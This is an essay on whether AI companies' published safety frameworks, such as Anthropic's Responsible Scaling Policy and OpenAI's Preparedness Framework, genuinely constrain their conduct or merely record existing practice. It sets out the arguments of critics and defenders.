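# Whether AI companies' safety frameworks constrain them or are written after the capabilities arrive

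## What a safety framework contains and what it would mean for one to constrain

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company describes which abilities of its models would be dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. These abilities are extreme: helping someone with little training make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help, or doing the research that produces the next generation of AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, published the first frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, and other companies followed. The companies write the frameworks and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has one of the dangerous abilities, although some laws now refer to the frameworks.

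Critics say AI companies mostly use their safety frameworks to record capabilities and practices that already exist, and rewrite the frameworks when following them would require sacrifices. Defenders say the frameworks have led to safeguards, delays and disclosures that would not otherwise have happened. The dispute mixes claims about when companies wrote the frameworks with claims about what the frameworks changed.

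### The first versions and the Seoul commitments

The idea came from outside the companies. In 2023 the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent organisation METR, were developing what they called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic (2023) credited them when it published version 1.0 of its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), effective 19 September 2023.

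A month later, shortly before hosting a summit on AI safety, the British government described the same form in *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023). A company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and prepare to pause if the protections were not ready. The government offered these practices as options and required none of them. In a statement for the summit, Anthropic explained the need for such a protocol by asking readers to imagine a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power. AI developers often learn what an AI model can do only after they have trained it.

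OpenAI published the next framework, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

Governments then got more companies to promise what three were already doing. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted the voluntary pledges in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without mitigation, to explain how they would stay below them and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies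 spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), all sixteen were to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, if they had not already done so.

The Seoul text gave the companies considerable discretion. They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment context, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached it. They could also change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

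By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number depends on what counts as a framework. The survey's March edition noted that IBM and Samsung, both Seoul signatories, had published similar documents, but did not count them.

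### The parts of a framework

A full framework has five working parts, and the first versions from Anthropic and OpenAI contain all of them in some form.

A **capability threshold** is a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic attached its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that it modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model would need the third level, ASL-3, if it met either of two conditions. One was that access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, which is a matter of judgement. The other was that it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a set list of tasks.

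Most frameworks base their thresholds on capabilities, though companies could have chosen another basis. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, compares the options in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A numerical limit on risk, like those aviation regulators set per flight hour, would be the most direct threshold, but nobody has the data to estimate the risk. Capabilities are a better guide to danger than computing power and are easier to measure than risk.

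A threshold also needs a baseline against which to measure added danger. In 2023, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline, so a rival's dangerous model would not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum treats the choice of baseline as unsettled. A fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, but a baseline that changes with the models on the market allows what the Forum calls "risk creep".

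**The evaluation** tests whether a model is near the threshold. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in technique) and also every three months. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a safety margin of about sixfold. A model that just avoids triggering them has about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. By the next test it has at most four times as much, or two thirds of the dangerous amount, so the tests should trigger while there is still time to stop. OpenAI chose a shorter interval, a doubling of effective compute, and planned to test versions of the model that it had tuned for misuse and stripped of safeguards, to see the worst case.

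**The safeguard standard** describes the protections required once a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had one part for training and storing a model and another for releasing it. Before training such a model, the company would secure its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so well that criminals were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. Before release, leading experts would have to attack the safeguards for many hours and fail to extract seriously dangerous help. Anthropic stressed that it was committing to pass this test and not merely to run it, which is a stricter promise because a company can always run a test but may not be able to pass it.

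OpenAI's standard scored risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. The company would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. A company can also apply a standard before it knows whether a model has reached the threshold, which is called activation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers did this as a precaution in 2025.

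**The decision procedure** determines who reviews the test results and who acts on them. At OpenAI in 2023, a technical team reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which made recommendations to the chief executive or someone he designated. That person made the decision, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI stated explicitly that its leadership could also decide without the advisory group. Anthropic instead specified what the company would do if a test raised an alarm. If the next level's security was ready, the company would put it in place and continue training. Otherwise, it would stop training while staff checked whether the alarm was false. If it was, the company would write better tests and amend the document before resuming. If the alarm was real, training would wait until the security was ready. If the model had already passed the level, the company would immediately lock down access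 to the weights and consider deleting them.

**The rule for amending the text** affects all the other parts, since a company that cannot meet its own standard may be able to change it. Anthropic required board approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of its governing bodies, and promised to show each change in the document before acting on it. It expected most changes to be small additions. It also reserved the right to loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. At OpenAI, a proposed amendment came with evidence for and against it and then went through the ordinary decision process, which ended with the chief executive.

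Not every company adopted every part. In METR's December 2025 count, all twelve frameworks had a rule for updating the text, nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. METR also notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains rather than catastrophic risk alone, and that xAI and Magic, unlike most others, rely heavily on benchmark scores to assess their models.

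### Commitments of the form "if X, then Y"

A threshold and a standard together make an if-then commitment, a promise that "if a model can do X, we will have Y in place or stop". In the typical case Bengio and colleagues give, the developer commits to tighten security, restrict use and monitor it in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

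If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the future can agree on them. Someone who expects no dangerous models for decades gives up nothing by signing, while someone who expects them next year gets a plan. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company avoids both paying for safeguards too early and starting on them too late. But security against skilled thieves takes long preparation, and a company that waits for a dangerous capability to appear before starting that work will have to stop or break its word. Anthropic accepted this consequence in 2023 and committed to pause whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with its policy. In its submission to the British summit, Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

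Such a promise constrains a company only if someone can tell when the condition is met. In 2023 the UK government asked for tests specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached a threshold. It conceded in the same passage that the science of evaluation was too young to make this possible for every risk. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks, no standardised audits, and too little public information to conduct them. They call the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

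### Order and effect

Whether a company wrote a given part of its framework before or after any model had the relevant capability is a separate question from whether that part led the company to do anything it would not otherwise have done.

A single framework can contain some parts written before the capabilities they cover and others written after, so the order has to be established for each part. In the first version of Anthropic's framework, ASL-2 described measures for models that already existed, many of which the company had already promised elsewhere. ASL-3 described models that did not yet exist, and Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but committed to defining it before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In December 2023, OpenAI defined its most severe risk thresholds well before any model reached them and called them "speculative", but its sample tests had the letters X and Y in place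 of pass marks.

It is harder to determine whether a framework has any effect, since nobody can observe what a company would have done without it. Suppose that a company writes in 2023 that it will release any model able to break into a power grid's control systems unaided only to customers whose identity it has checked. For three years no model comes close. By the time one does, the company already checks every customer because its bank and its largest clients have insisted on it. The company wrote its threshold early and keeps its promise, but the launch goes just as it would have without the framework.

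Now suppose that the same model also gives novices real help with pathogens, a danger for which the company had no written safeguards. In March, after seeing the test results, the company adopts a standard that bars release until outside experts have spent a hundred hours trying to extract a usable protocol and have failed. The experts succeed twice, so the launch moves from April to July, and a competitor signs two customers who were tired of waiting. The standard delayed the release even though the company wrote it after the capability had arrived.

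Critics could fairly reply that a company which has already seen the model can pick a standard it already meets, and that most will. This is why it matters whether the standard is written before the model exists. A company writing years ahead does not know what it will have to give up to comply, so it canneasily tailor the standard to avoid sacrifices. Writing early therefore makes a constraint more likely but does not guarantee one. Writing late is grounds for suspicion, which a company can answer by giving something up to comply. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes a similar view of timing. In the passage that METR reproduces, it requires signatories to define at least one tier of risk that the model has not yet reached.

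### Three tests

For any model and any framework, the record can be put to three tests.

A threshold, test or standard came before a capability if the framework version that introduced it predates the first credible sign that a model had that capability. A claim that a framework was "in place" by some year is not enough to show this, because the company may have added the relevant part later.

A framework's requirements are those in the version in force when the model reached the threshold, or when the company decided it could not rule this out. Wording such as "we will not deploy until" creates a duty. If the text says "we may consider", the company is free to do as it likes, so its choice does not count as compliance.

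The best available sign that a framework changed what a company did is that the company gave something up to comply. It might have accepted weeks of delay, lost revenue or customers, given up computing power, or withheld a feature from the public. Companies seldom make such sacrifices for what they would have done anyway.

Cost is still an imperfect sign of constraint. A company can delay a model because of an accident, a regulator or bad publicity and cite its framework afterwards, so the order of events and the reasons the company gave at the time also matter. The test can also miss real constraints. Anthropic promised in 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Keeping that promise would cost money every year, but hardly anyone outside the company would know if the pause never came.

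## The case that frameworks follow capabilities

Sceptics argue that a safety framework mostly describes what the company was going to do anyway, because the company writes the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. A threshold that soon stopped a product would cost the company money, so in their view it defines only the levels it can already meet and leaves the higher ones vague. If a model still approaches a threshold, the company can change the threshold, so they conclude that the framework will never force the company to do anything it badly wants to avoid.

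### The company judges itself

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the leading developers' voluntary commitments. Judges cannot inspect the sentencing software because its maker keeps the method secret, and requiring disclosure would solve much of that problem. Rost argues that disclosure would do less for safety frameworks because the developers design the standards, run the evaluations and decide what to do about the results, while nobody outside a company has the authority to act on what it discloses.

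OpenAI's framework of April 2025 leaves the final decision with the chief executive, subject to the board, as the 2023 version did. The chief executive or a designee also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and decides what resources the work gets. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, sorted the document's provisions by whether they demand an action, request it or merely allow it, and found no demands among them. They studied what the text lets OpenAI do and did not examine the company's actual conduct.

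*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer, 2025) argues that AI companies have strong reasons not to make an honest estimate of the total risk, because it would put off investors and lead policymakers to ask whether these companies should exist. The paper appeared in a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but it gives the writers' own views and not the institute's. It also argues that under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company can investigate and overrule a test that wrongly flags a model as dangerous, but has no means of noticing when a test wrongly clears one. OpenAI will therefore tend to catch the errors that would delay a product and miss the ones that would let a dangerous product out.

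Outsiders also have trouble comparing one company's judgement with another's. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies have set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". A company can therefore justify a given release speed while claiming to keep much the same promises as its competitors.

The best objection is that a company that rigged its tests to clear every model would not get the results that several have reported. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. Rost also grants that several developers have delayed or restricted releases because of internal evaluations.

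A sceptic can reply that a company gives up little by declaring a threshold reached once the required safeguards are ready. An announcement that a model had crossed a threshold for which the company had prepared nothing would be more impressive. Outside testers do not remove the difficulty. Rost points out that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, depends on the companies for access and cannot block a launch. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI, found that none of the companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Still, the alerts are evidence against outright rigging, so if companies escape their thresholds, they mostly do it some other way.

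### The costly levels stay vague

One way frameworks can follow capabilities is by leaving the requirements for higher levels vague or undefined. In the mid-2025 texts that Stelling and colleagues read, Anthropic described its security measures for ASL-2 under six headings, described those for ASL-3 mostly as outcomes to achieve, and did not define ASL-4. OpenAI described its security measures for High in detail, but not those for Critical. The Emirati company G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, set out safeguards against misuse for its first three levels but not its fourth.

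Amazon's security section was the most detailed of all, at nearly three pages. It names the encryption standards and the key-management service that protect its models. Amazon already sells that service to its cloud customers, so much of the detail describes protections the company had before it wrote a framework, as sceptics would expect.

Collman and colleagues find the promise to stop similarly weak. OpenAI's 2023 ban on further developing models that scored critical exempted work that enhances safety, and it allowed other work if OpenAI could "reasonably assure" itself that the work was safe. OpenAI had described training on human feedback, a routine step in making a chatbot, as its main method of making models safe. If that counts as safety work, it is hard to say what the clause forbids. They call the clause "effectively toothless" and read the whole document as OpenAI saying, "This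 is the most cautious you can expect us to be."

However, a company may keep its framework vague because it honestly doesn't know what rules future models will need. If it writes detailed rules for models it has never seen, it may get them wrong, and some people at Anthropic think their company did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, as writing that "specifying crisp thresholds years in advance in a sensible way was extremely hard". Thomas thinks the original approach distorted the company's priorities and did little to reduce risk.

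Holden Karnofsky, who pressed for the later changes to Anthropic's policy, argues that companies do not know enough to choose binding commitments wisely. By Mowshowitz's account, Karnofsky does not think Anthropic should slow down merely because it cannot prevent the theft of its models' weights, even for a model that could greatly speed up AI research. The 2023 policy would have required a pause then. That pause would have been for a bad reason if Karnofsky is right, but if he is wrong, Anthropic dropped the rule just as it began to matter. Mowshowitz fears that a company that no longer has to stop will also invest less in security.

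Stelling and colleagues partly support the defence from ignorance. They suggest that good methods for measuring the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet for companies to adopt. They also find that companies describe their security measures more precisely than their safeguards against misuse, perhaps because security teams can borrow from an established field. Protecting a model from skilled thieves is expensive, so cost alone probably doesn't explain what companies leave vague.

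But a company doesn't need to forecast anything to say what result its safeguards must achieve, who can stop a launch and which outsiders will check. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, yet Stelling and colleagues find the widest gap between the typical framework and the best available practice in this area. Collman and colleagues add that a company could put a rough number on the risk it will accept and revise it later, as NASA does. They also note that Anthropic dropped its promise to budget for a pause, which required money but no knowledge of future models.

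So companies had a fair reason to leave out early detail about test scores and technical measures, which could well have been wrong. That reason does not justify leaving out auditors, vetoes or a reserve fund. The two explanations for the gaps also predict different behavior. If ignorance is the main reason, companies should fill in each level as they learn more, before a model reaches it. If the burden of commitments is the main reason, they should wait until they have the safeguards before writing them down.

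### The company can amend the text

A company can set specific thresholds and later remove them. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft framework with such thresholds in February 2025. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds, as Stelling and colleagues report. This sequence fits the sceptics' account, although the thresholds were in a draft and nobody outside xAI knows why they were removed.

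Revisions at other companies also tend to loosen commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of the revisions often left these changes out. The accounts missed 64% of the material changes under a strict standard, which requires them to make clear which way a commitment moved, and 30% under a lenient one, which requires them only to mention the kind of commitment affected. Under the strict standard, they missed 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

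These figures are probably not exact. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, which raises the share of weakenings. AI models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

A company may not even need to amend its framework, because a clause about competitors can release it from its safeguards when competition makes them hardest to keep. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, the company could lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2025 framework also gives the chief executive more room to release dangerous capabilities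 when other developers have done so.

Companies can answer that a framework nobody could amend would preserve every early mistake, and that amending it in public exposes them to criticism. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each revision of its policy since version 2.2. In February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards, it explained its reasons at length. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025, so it was hardly a hasty rewrite to clear one model. Even Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and believes Anthropic should answer for breaking its promises, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it.

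However, publicity lets outsiders complain about a change without giving them the power to prevent it. By the time the change was public, many had relied on the old text. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the general point that people want commitments they can rely on when circumstances turn unfavourable. The long internal discussion makes this worse in one respect, because for about a year outsiders kept trusting promises that some staff were already thinking of replacing.

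### The strong and the moderate version

These arguments show that a company can prevent its framework from constraining it, but not that it always will. A person who could cancel a standing order to a charity at any time may still pay it for years, because cancelling is awkward or because they meant to keep giving. The sceptics' conclusion needs a further claim about how companies use their freedom, and that claim has a weaker and a stronger version.

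The strong version of this argument holds that frameworks never change a company's decisions. The moderate version holds that they change decisions only when the company has little to give up, and that companies find a way out when complying would require a large sacrifice. Evidence that a framework led a company to make a small sacrifice would contradict the strong version but fit the moderate one.

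| When a model reaches a threshold | Strong version | Moderate version |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are nearly ready | The company does only what it had already planned | The company finishes or improves them because of the framework |
| Safeguards need a few more weeks | The model comes out on the planned date, unless something else delays it | The company may accept the delay |
| Safeguards need many months and rivals are ahead | The company amends the text, uses an exception or decides that the model is below the threshold | The same |

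If a company delayed even one release because of its framework, however briefly, that would refute the strong version. The moderate version would be refuted only if a company accepted a long and expensive pause because its framework required one. Mowshowitz accepts this test, writing that he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at an important cost.

The fair measure of a sacrifice is the cost the company expected when it decided, since a sceptic could call any sacrifice cheap once the company has made it. If a company held back its best model for three months while rivals signed up customers, the decision was expensive even if the company later recovered all the revenue.

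Mowshowitz holds the moderate version. He complains that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient", but accepts that the policy produced modestly stronger safeguards and led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks of their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, also holds the moderate version, although he sounds more absolute when he calls Anthropic's policy "empty". His general claim is that when companies promise to do something expensive later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due".

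None of the other critics defends the strong version as an account of how companies behave. Collman and colleagues argue that the frameworks are inadequate to the danger, which could be true even if companies followed them fully. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current texts are more useful for a company's own learning than for holding it to account from outside, and warn that a published framework may understate or overstate what a company does in practice. Rost grants that developers have delayed releases after their own tests, and so does not hold the strong version. Coggins and colleagues come closest to it, but their claim is only about what one document guarantees.

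The early evidence is mixed. A study cited in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had kept earlier voluntary pledges unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. This fits the moderate version if watermarking takes less effort than securing weights, although those pledges were not safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a public summary of a model's tests and safeguards, despite having promised in its framework to share its evaluation results. This looks worse than the moderate version predicts, because publishing a summary takes very little effort.

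The absence of a pause is harder to interpret. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would eventually force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 Mowshowitz put it at roughly 0%. This could mean that the promise was hollow, as sceptics can argue, or that Anthropic finished its safeguards each time before it needed them. If the company hurried to do so to avoid a pause, its framework changed what it did. A better test of the moderate version is a threshold like OpenAI's Critical, which requires safeguards during development and so can delay a model before it earns any revenue.

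## The case that frameworks change what companies do

Defenders of safety frameworks accept much of the sceptics' case. Few expect a company to ruin itself to keep a promise it wrote for itself. They argue that a framework has effects long before that point, because it makes releasing a model without safeguards harder, gives safety staff a deadline, lets outsiders compare what the company does with what it promised, and gives legislators a practice to copy.

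Most of the people who first made this case had a stake in it. Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky helped devise the frameworks. Karnofsky (2023) disclosed in *We're not ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic helped draft the first version of that policy. Their involvement is a reason to discount their praise for the frameworks somewhat and to pay extra attention to their admissions of failure.

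### A promise makes it costly to release without safeguards

Suppose a company has finished a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen, but its safeguards need another two months of work. Without a framework, the company can release the model on schedule, and critics can only say that it should have been more careful. If it has already said in a published framework that releasing such a model without those safeguards is unsafe, it must either wait or publicly reverse that judgement.

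Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the pressure as embarrassment. A company looks bad when it misses a standard it has publicly tied to safety, so it works to meet the standard even if no law requires it to. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, think Anthropic risked more than embarrassment. While it still promised to pause, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn heavy public scrutiny and possibly the attention of regulators.

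Hubinger (2023) explains in *RSPs are pauses done right* why a company would expose itself to this. The strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies give up value they might have later more willingly than value they have now. Advocates should therefore get the promise before the model exists. Once it exists, the company is reluctant again, and only concern for its reputation makes it keep the promise. A company might well give up two months of sales to protect its reputation, but probably not a year's lead over its rivals.

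Early advocates tried to make companies reluctant to use even the exceptions that frameworks allowed. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed a competitor clause similar to the one in version 2 of Anthropic's policy. A company that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe, which few companies would want to do.

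Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the idea, now thinks this clause assumed too much about what tests could show. A company may lose the ability to show that its model is safe long before anyone can show that the model is dangerous. If the company raises the alarm in between, people may not believe it.

### A threshold gives safety teams a deadline

METR argued that writing a framework turns a company's general wish to be careful into a list of tasks. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky added that a company expecting to reach a threshold in a certain number of years can work backwards to decide when to staff its teams and what they must finish before the threshold is reached.

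Suppose a company expects to have a dangerous model in eighteen months and needs twelve months to secure the model's weights. It has six months to hire the people who will do the work. The head of security can tell the chief executive that a hiring freeze will delay the launch, which is a stronger argument than saying that security is important.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the leaders, makes this routine. Staff estimate how much computing power a model would need to cross the early thresholds and share their forecasts with the chief executive and the rest of the organisation. The company publishes a security roadmap with projected dates. Once a model is advanced enough to need the full tests, the company has four weeks from the start of testing to confirm that its security matches the model's capabilities. If it cannot,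 it halts its most advanced development until it can.

The safeguard standard also defines when teams have done enough. Amazon, for example, asks whether its safeguards prevent malicious users from reliably drawing out the dangerous capability, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*.

Anthropic staff seem to have felt pressure early to meet the deadline for the company's ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky's Carnegie paper quotes the company as saying that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the standard in time. Some of that hiring would probably have happened anyway, since the whole company was growing.

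### A public text gives outsiders a yardstick

Before AI companies had frameworks, they could answer calls for more care by saying they were already careful. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, argued that a concrete public policy lets outsiders debate whether the policy is adequate and press for particular improvements. He did this himself with the first version of Anthropic's policy. He praised it for tying specific test results to specific actions, but noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet worked out suitable audits of the company's security. He also wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy.

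The sceptics also rely on companies publishing their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues could grade twelve frameworks, and Zhu could count the weakened commitments, only because the documents were public. Their criticisms are therefore some evidence that publication helps outsiders find faults, although finding a weakened commitment does not make the company restore it.

Employees can also use a public text to question changes to safeguards. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed they met the standard. Since then, Karnofsky says, when someone proposes changing a safeguard or exempting a customer from it, colleagues have often pointed out that the company will have to explain the change in its next update. This discourages risky changes but does not forbid them.

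Defenders also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have the best safeguards. Karnofsky once expected companies to compete over the wording of their frameworks, but he now thinks they compete over what outsiders can see them do. In his account, employees who believe in the framework get their company to do something good, such as publishing a frank report on its risks, and other companies come under pressure to match it. If he is right, even a loosely worded framework can change what companies do, but only if some company has such employees.

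### A tried practice gives legislators something to copy

METR presented the frameworks as a first step that companies could take while governments prepared stronger rules. Companies would try tests and safeguards and learn which were practical. Regulators could then borrow the methods that worked and hire people who had used them.

In his Carnegie paper, Karnofsky sketched a timetable in which more institutions would publish voluntary commitments over the next year or two, followed by industry standards and outside audits. Governments could write regulations once the practices were mature enough, perhaps as soon as about two years later. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued for releasing risk-management practices early and improving them through use, as companies do with AI products.

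Hubinger had a political reason for starting with the companies. If most of them have accepted a safety standard and a few are going ahead without it, the obvious remedy is for governments to make it compulsory. Karnofsky thought voluntary practices would help whether or not governments wanted strict rules. Governments that did would treat the practices as a minimum, and if governments did not, the practices might be the best anyone could get.

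California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that call for frameworks. However, Karnofsky concedes that no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about which practices are feasible without slowing the industry, so it is much easier to require what companies already do.

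If companies mostly use frameworks to record what they already do, laws that copy the frameworks will mostly require what the leading companies already do. Such laws can still raise standards at companies that would otherwise do less, and they make it harder for the leading companies to lower theirs.

Some critics feared that legislators would adopt the companies' rules in place of stricter ones. After readers raised this worry in October 2023, METR edited its essay to make clear that frameworks were no substitute for regulation. Christiano wrote that he would have significant reservations about frameworks if he thought they made regulation harder. Nobody can observe which laws would have passed without the frameworks, so even laws that closely copied them would not show whether the frameworks helped.

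### What Anthropic says its policy achieved

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, which dropped the earlier promise to pause. The company also assessed how the previous versions had worked. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions after that assessment, by July.

The clearest success Anthropic claims is in blocking misuse. To meet its ASL-3 standard for release, it developed classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

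Karnofsky gives the policy credit for this. He says researchers gave priority to the filters largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules. Researchers had to invent the filters, and engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them strong without making them too expensive to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure that partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same filters.

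Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, took part in decisions across the company that affected it. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the policy, some staff would have prioritised the work and others would not, leaving weak defences, but he is less sure that the goal was worth all the effort.

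Karnofsky calls the framework's effect on security mixed. Anthropic built up its security staff and skills faster and worked hard to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which makes a large model harder to steal. But he worries that this left too little effort for many small, unglamorous improvements. Staff also disagreed about whether the standard required Anthropic to stop a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights. He thinks that if it did, the goal was unrealistic in the time available, and if it did not, Anthropic would probably have met the standard even without the new limits on data transfer.

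The next level, ASL-4, produced no such urgency. Staff generally understood it to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Otherwise, Anthropic could try measures that were unlikely to work, or improve its security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

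Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because the opposite finding would have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but his account shows how a promise that is hard to keep can backfire by giving staff a motive to doubt any test result that could stop the company.

Anthropic, like Mowshowitz, credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. The order of events fits that claim, but the idea came from METR, so other companies might have adopted it without Anthropic's example.

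Anthropic itself says the thresholds did much less to create agreement about the risks. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing is not enough to show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

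Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed this account of its internal decisions. Karnofsky also had a reason to say that the policy worked for achievable goals and failed for unachievable ones, since his rewrite was meant to fix that problem. But his description of the filters is detailed, and he admits faults in an approach he helped design. His account is decent evidence that the framework affected one important safeguard.

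### Stopping development or speeding up safeguards

In 2023, several defenders argued that frameworks could stop development. Hubinger argued that a company whose models might be capable of taking over would have to show that it understood them before scaling further. If it could not, it would have to move resources from scaling to interpretability, the study of how models work inside. METR wrote that a company might commit to an indefinite pause for the most extreme capabilities. Christiano thought that a very good framework, carried out effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, partly because companies would pause when their protections were clearly inadequate.

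The weak defence is that frameworks speed up safeguards and disclosure but do not stop development. Karnofsky agrees and says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. His earlier writing mostly supports that claim. In 2023 he hoped frameworks would build agreement on pausing under certain conditions, and he expected that agreement to lead to better regulation. In 2024 he warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies "from racing toward large commercial opportunities". But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

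The weak defence is compatible with moderate scepticism. Karnofsky does not believe such a policy will make any leading company pause or slow down much unilaterally. Williams and Freund, who came to view Anthropic's new policy fairly favourably, had also thought a pause was unlikely while the old promise was in force. Weak defenders and moderate sceptics both expect companies to build safeguards sooner and make small sacrifices but find ways to avoid large ones, though they disagree about how valuable this is.

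The answer depends partly on where the danger lies. Having good filters a year earlier matters a great deal if most of the danger comes from novices trying to make known pathogens, because the filters remove much of that risk, but filters on biology questions do little about AI systems that their developers cannot control. Karnofsky grants that misuse by novices is not the gravest danger, but hopes that what Anthropic learned from the filters will help with other dangers.

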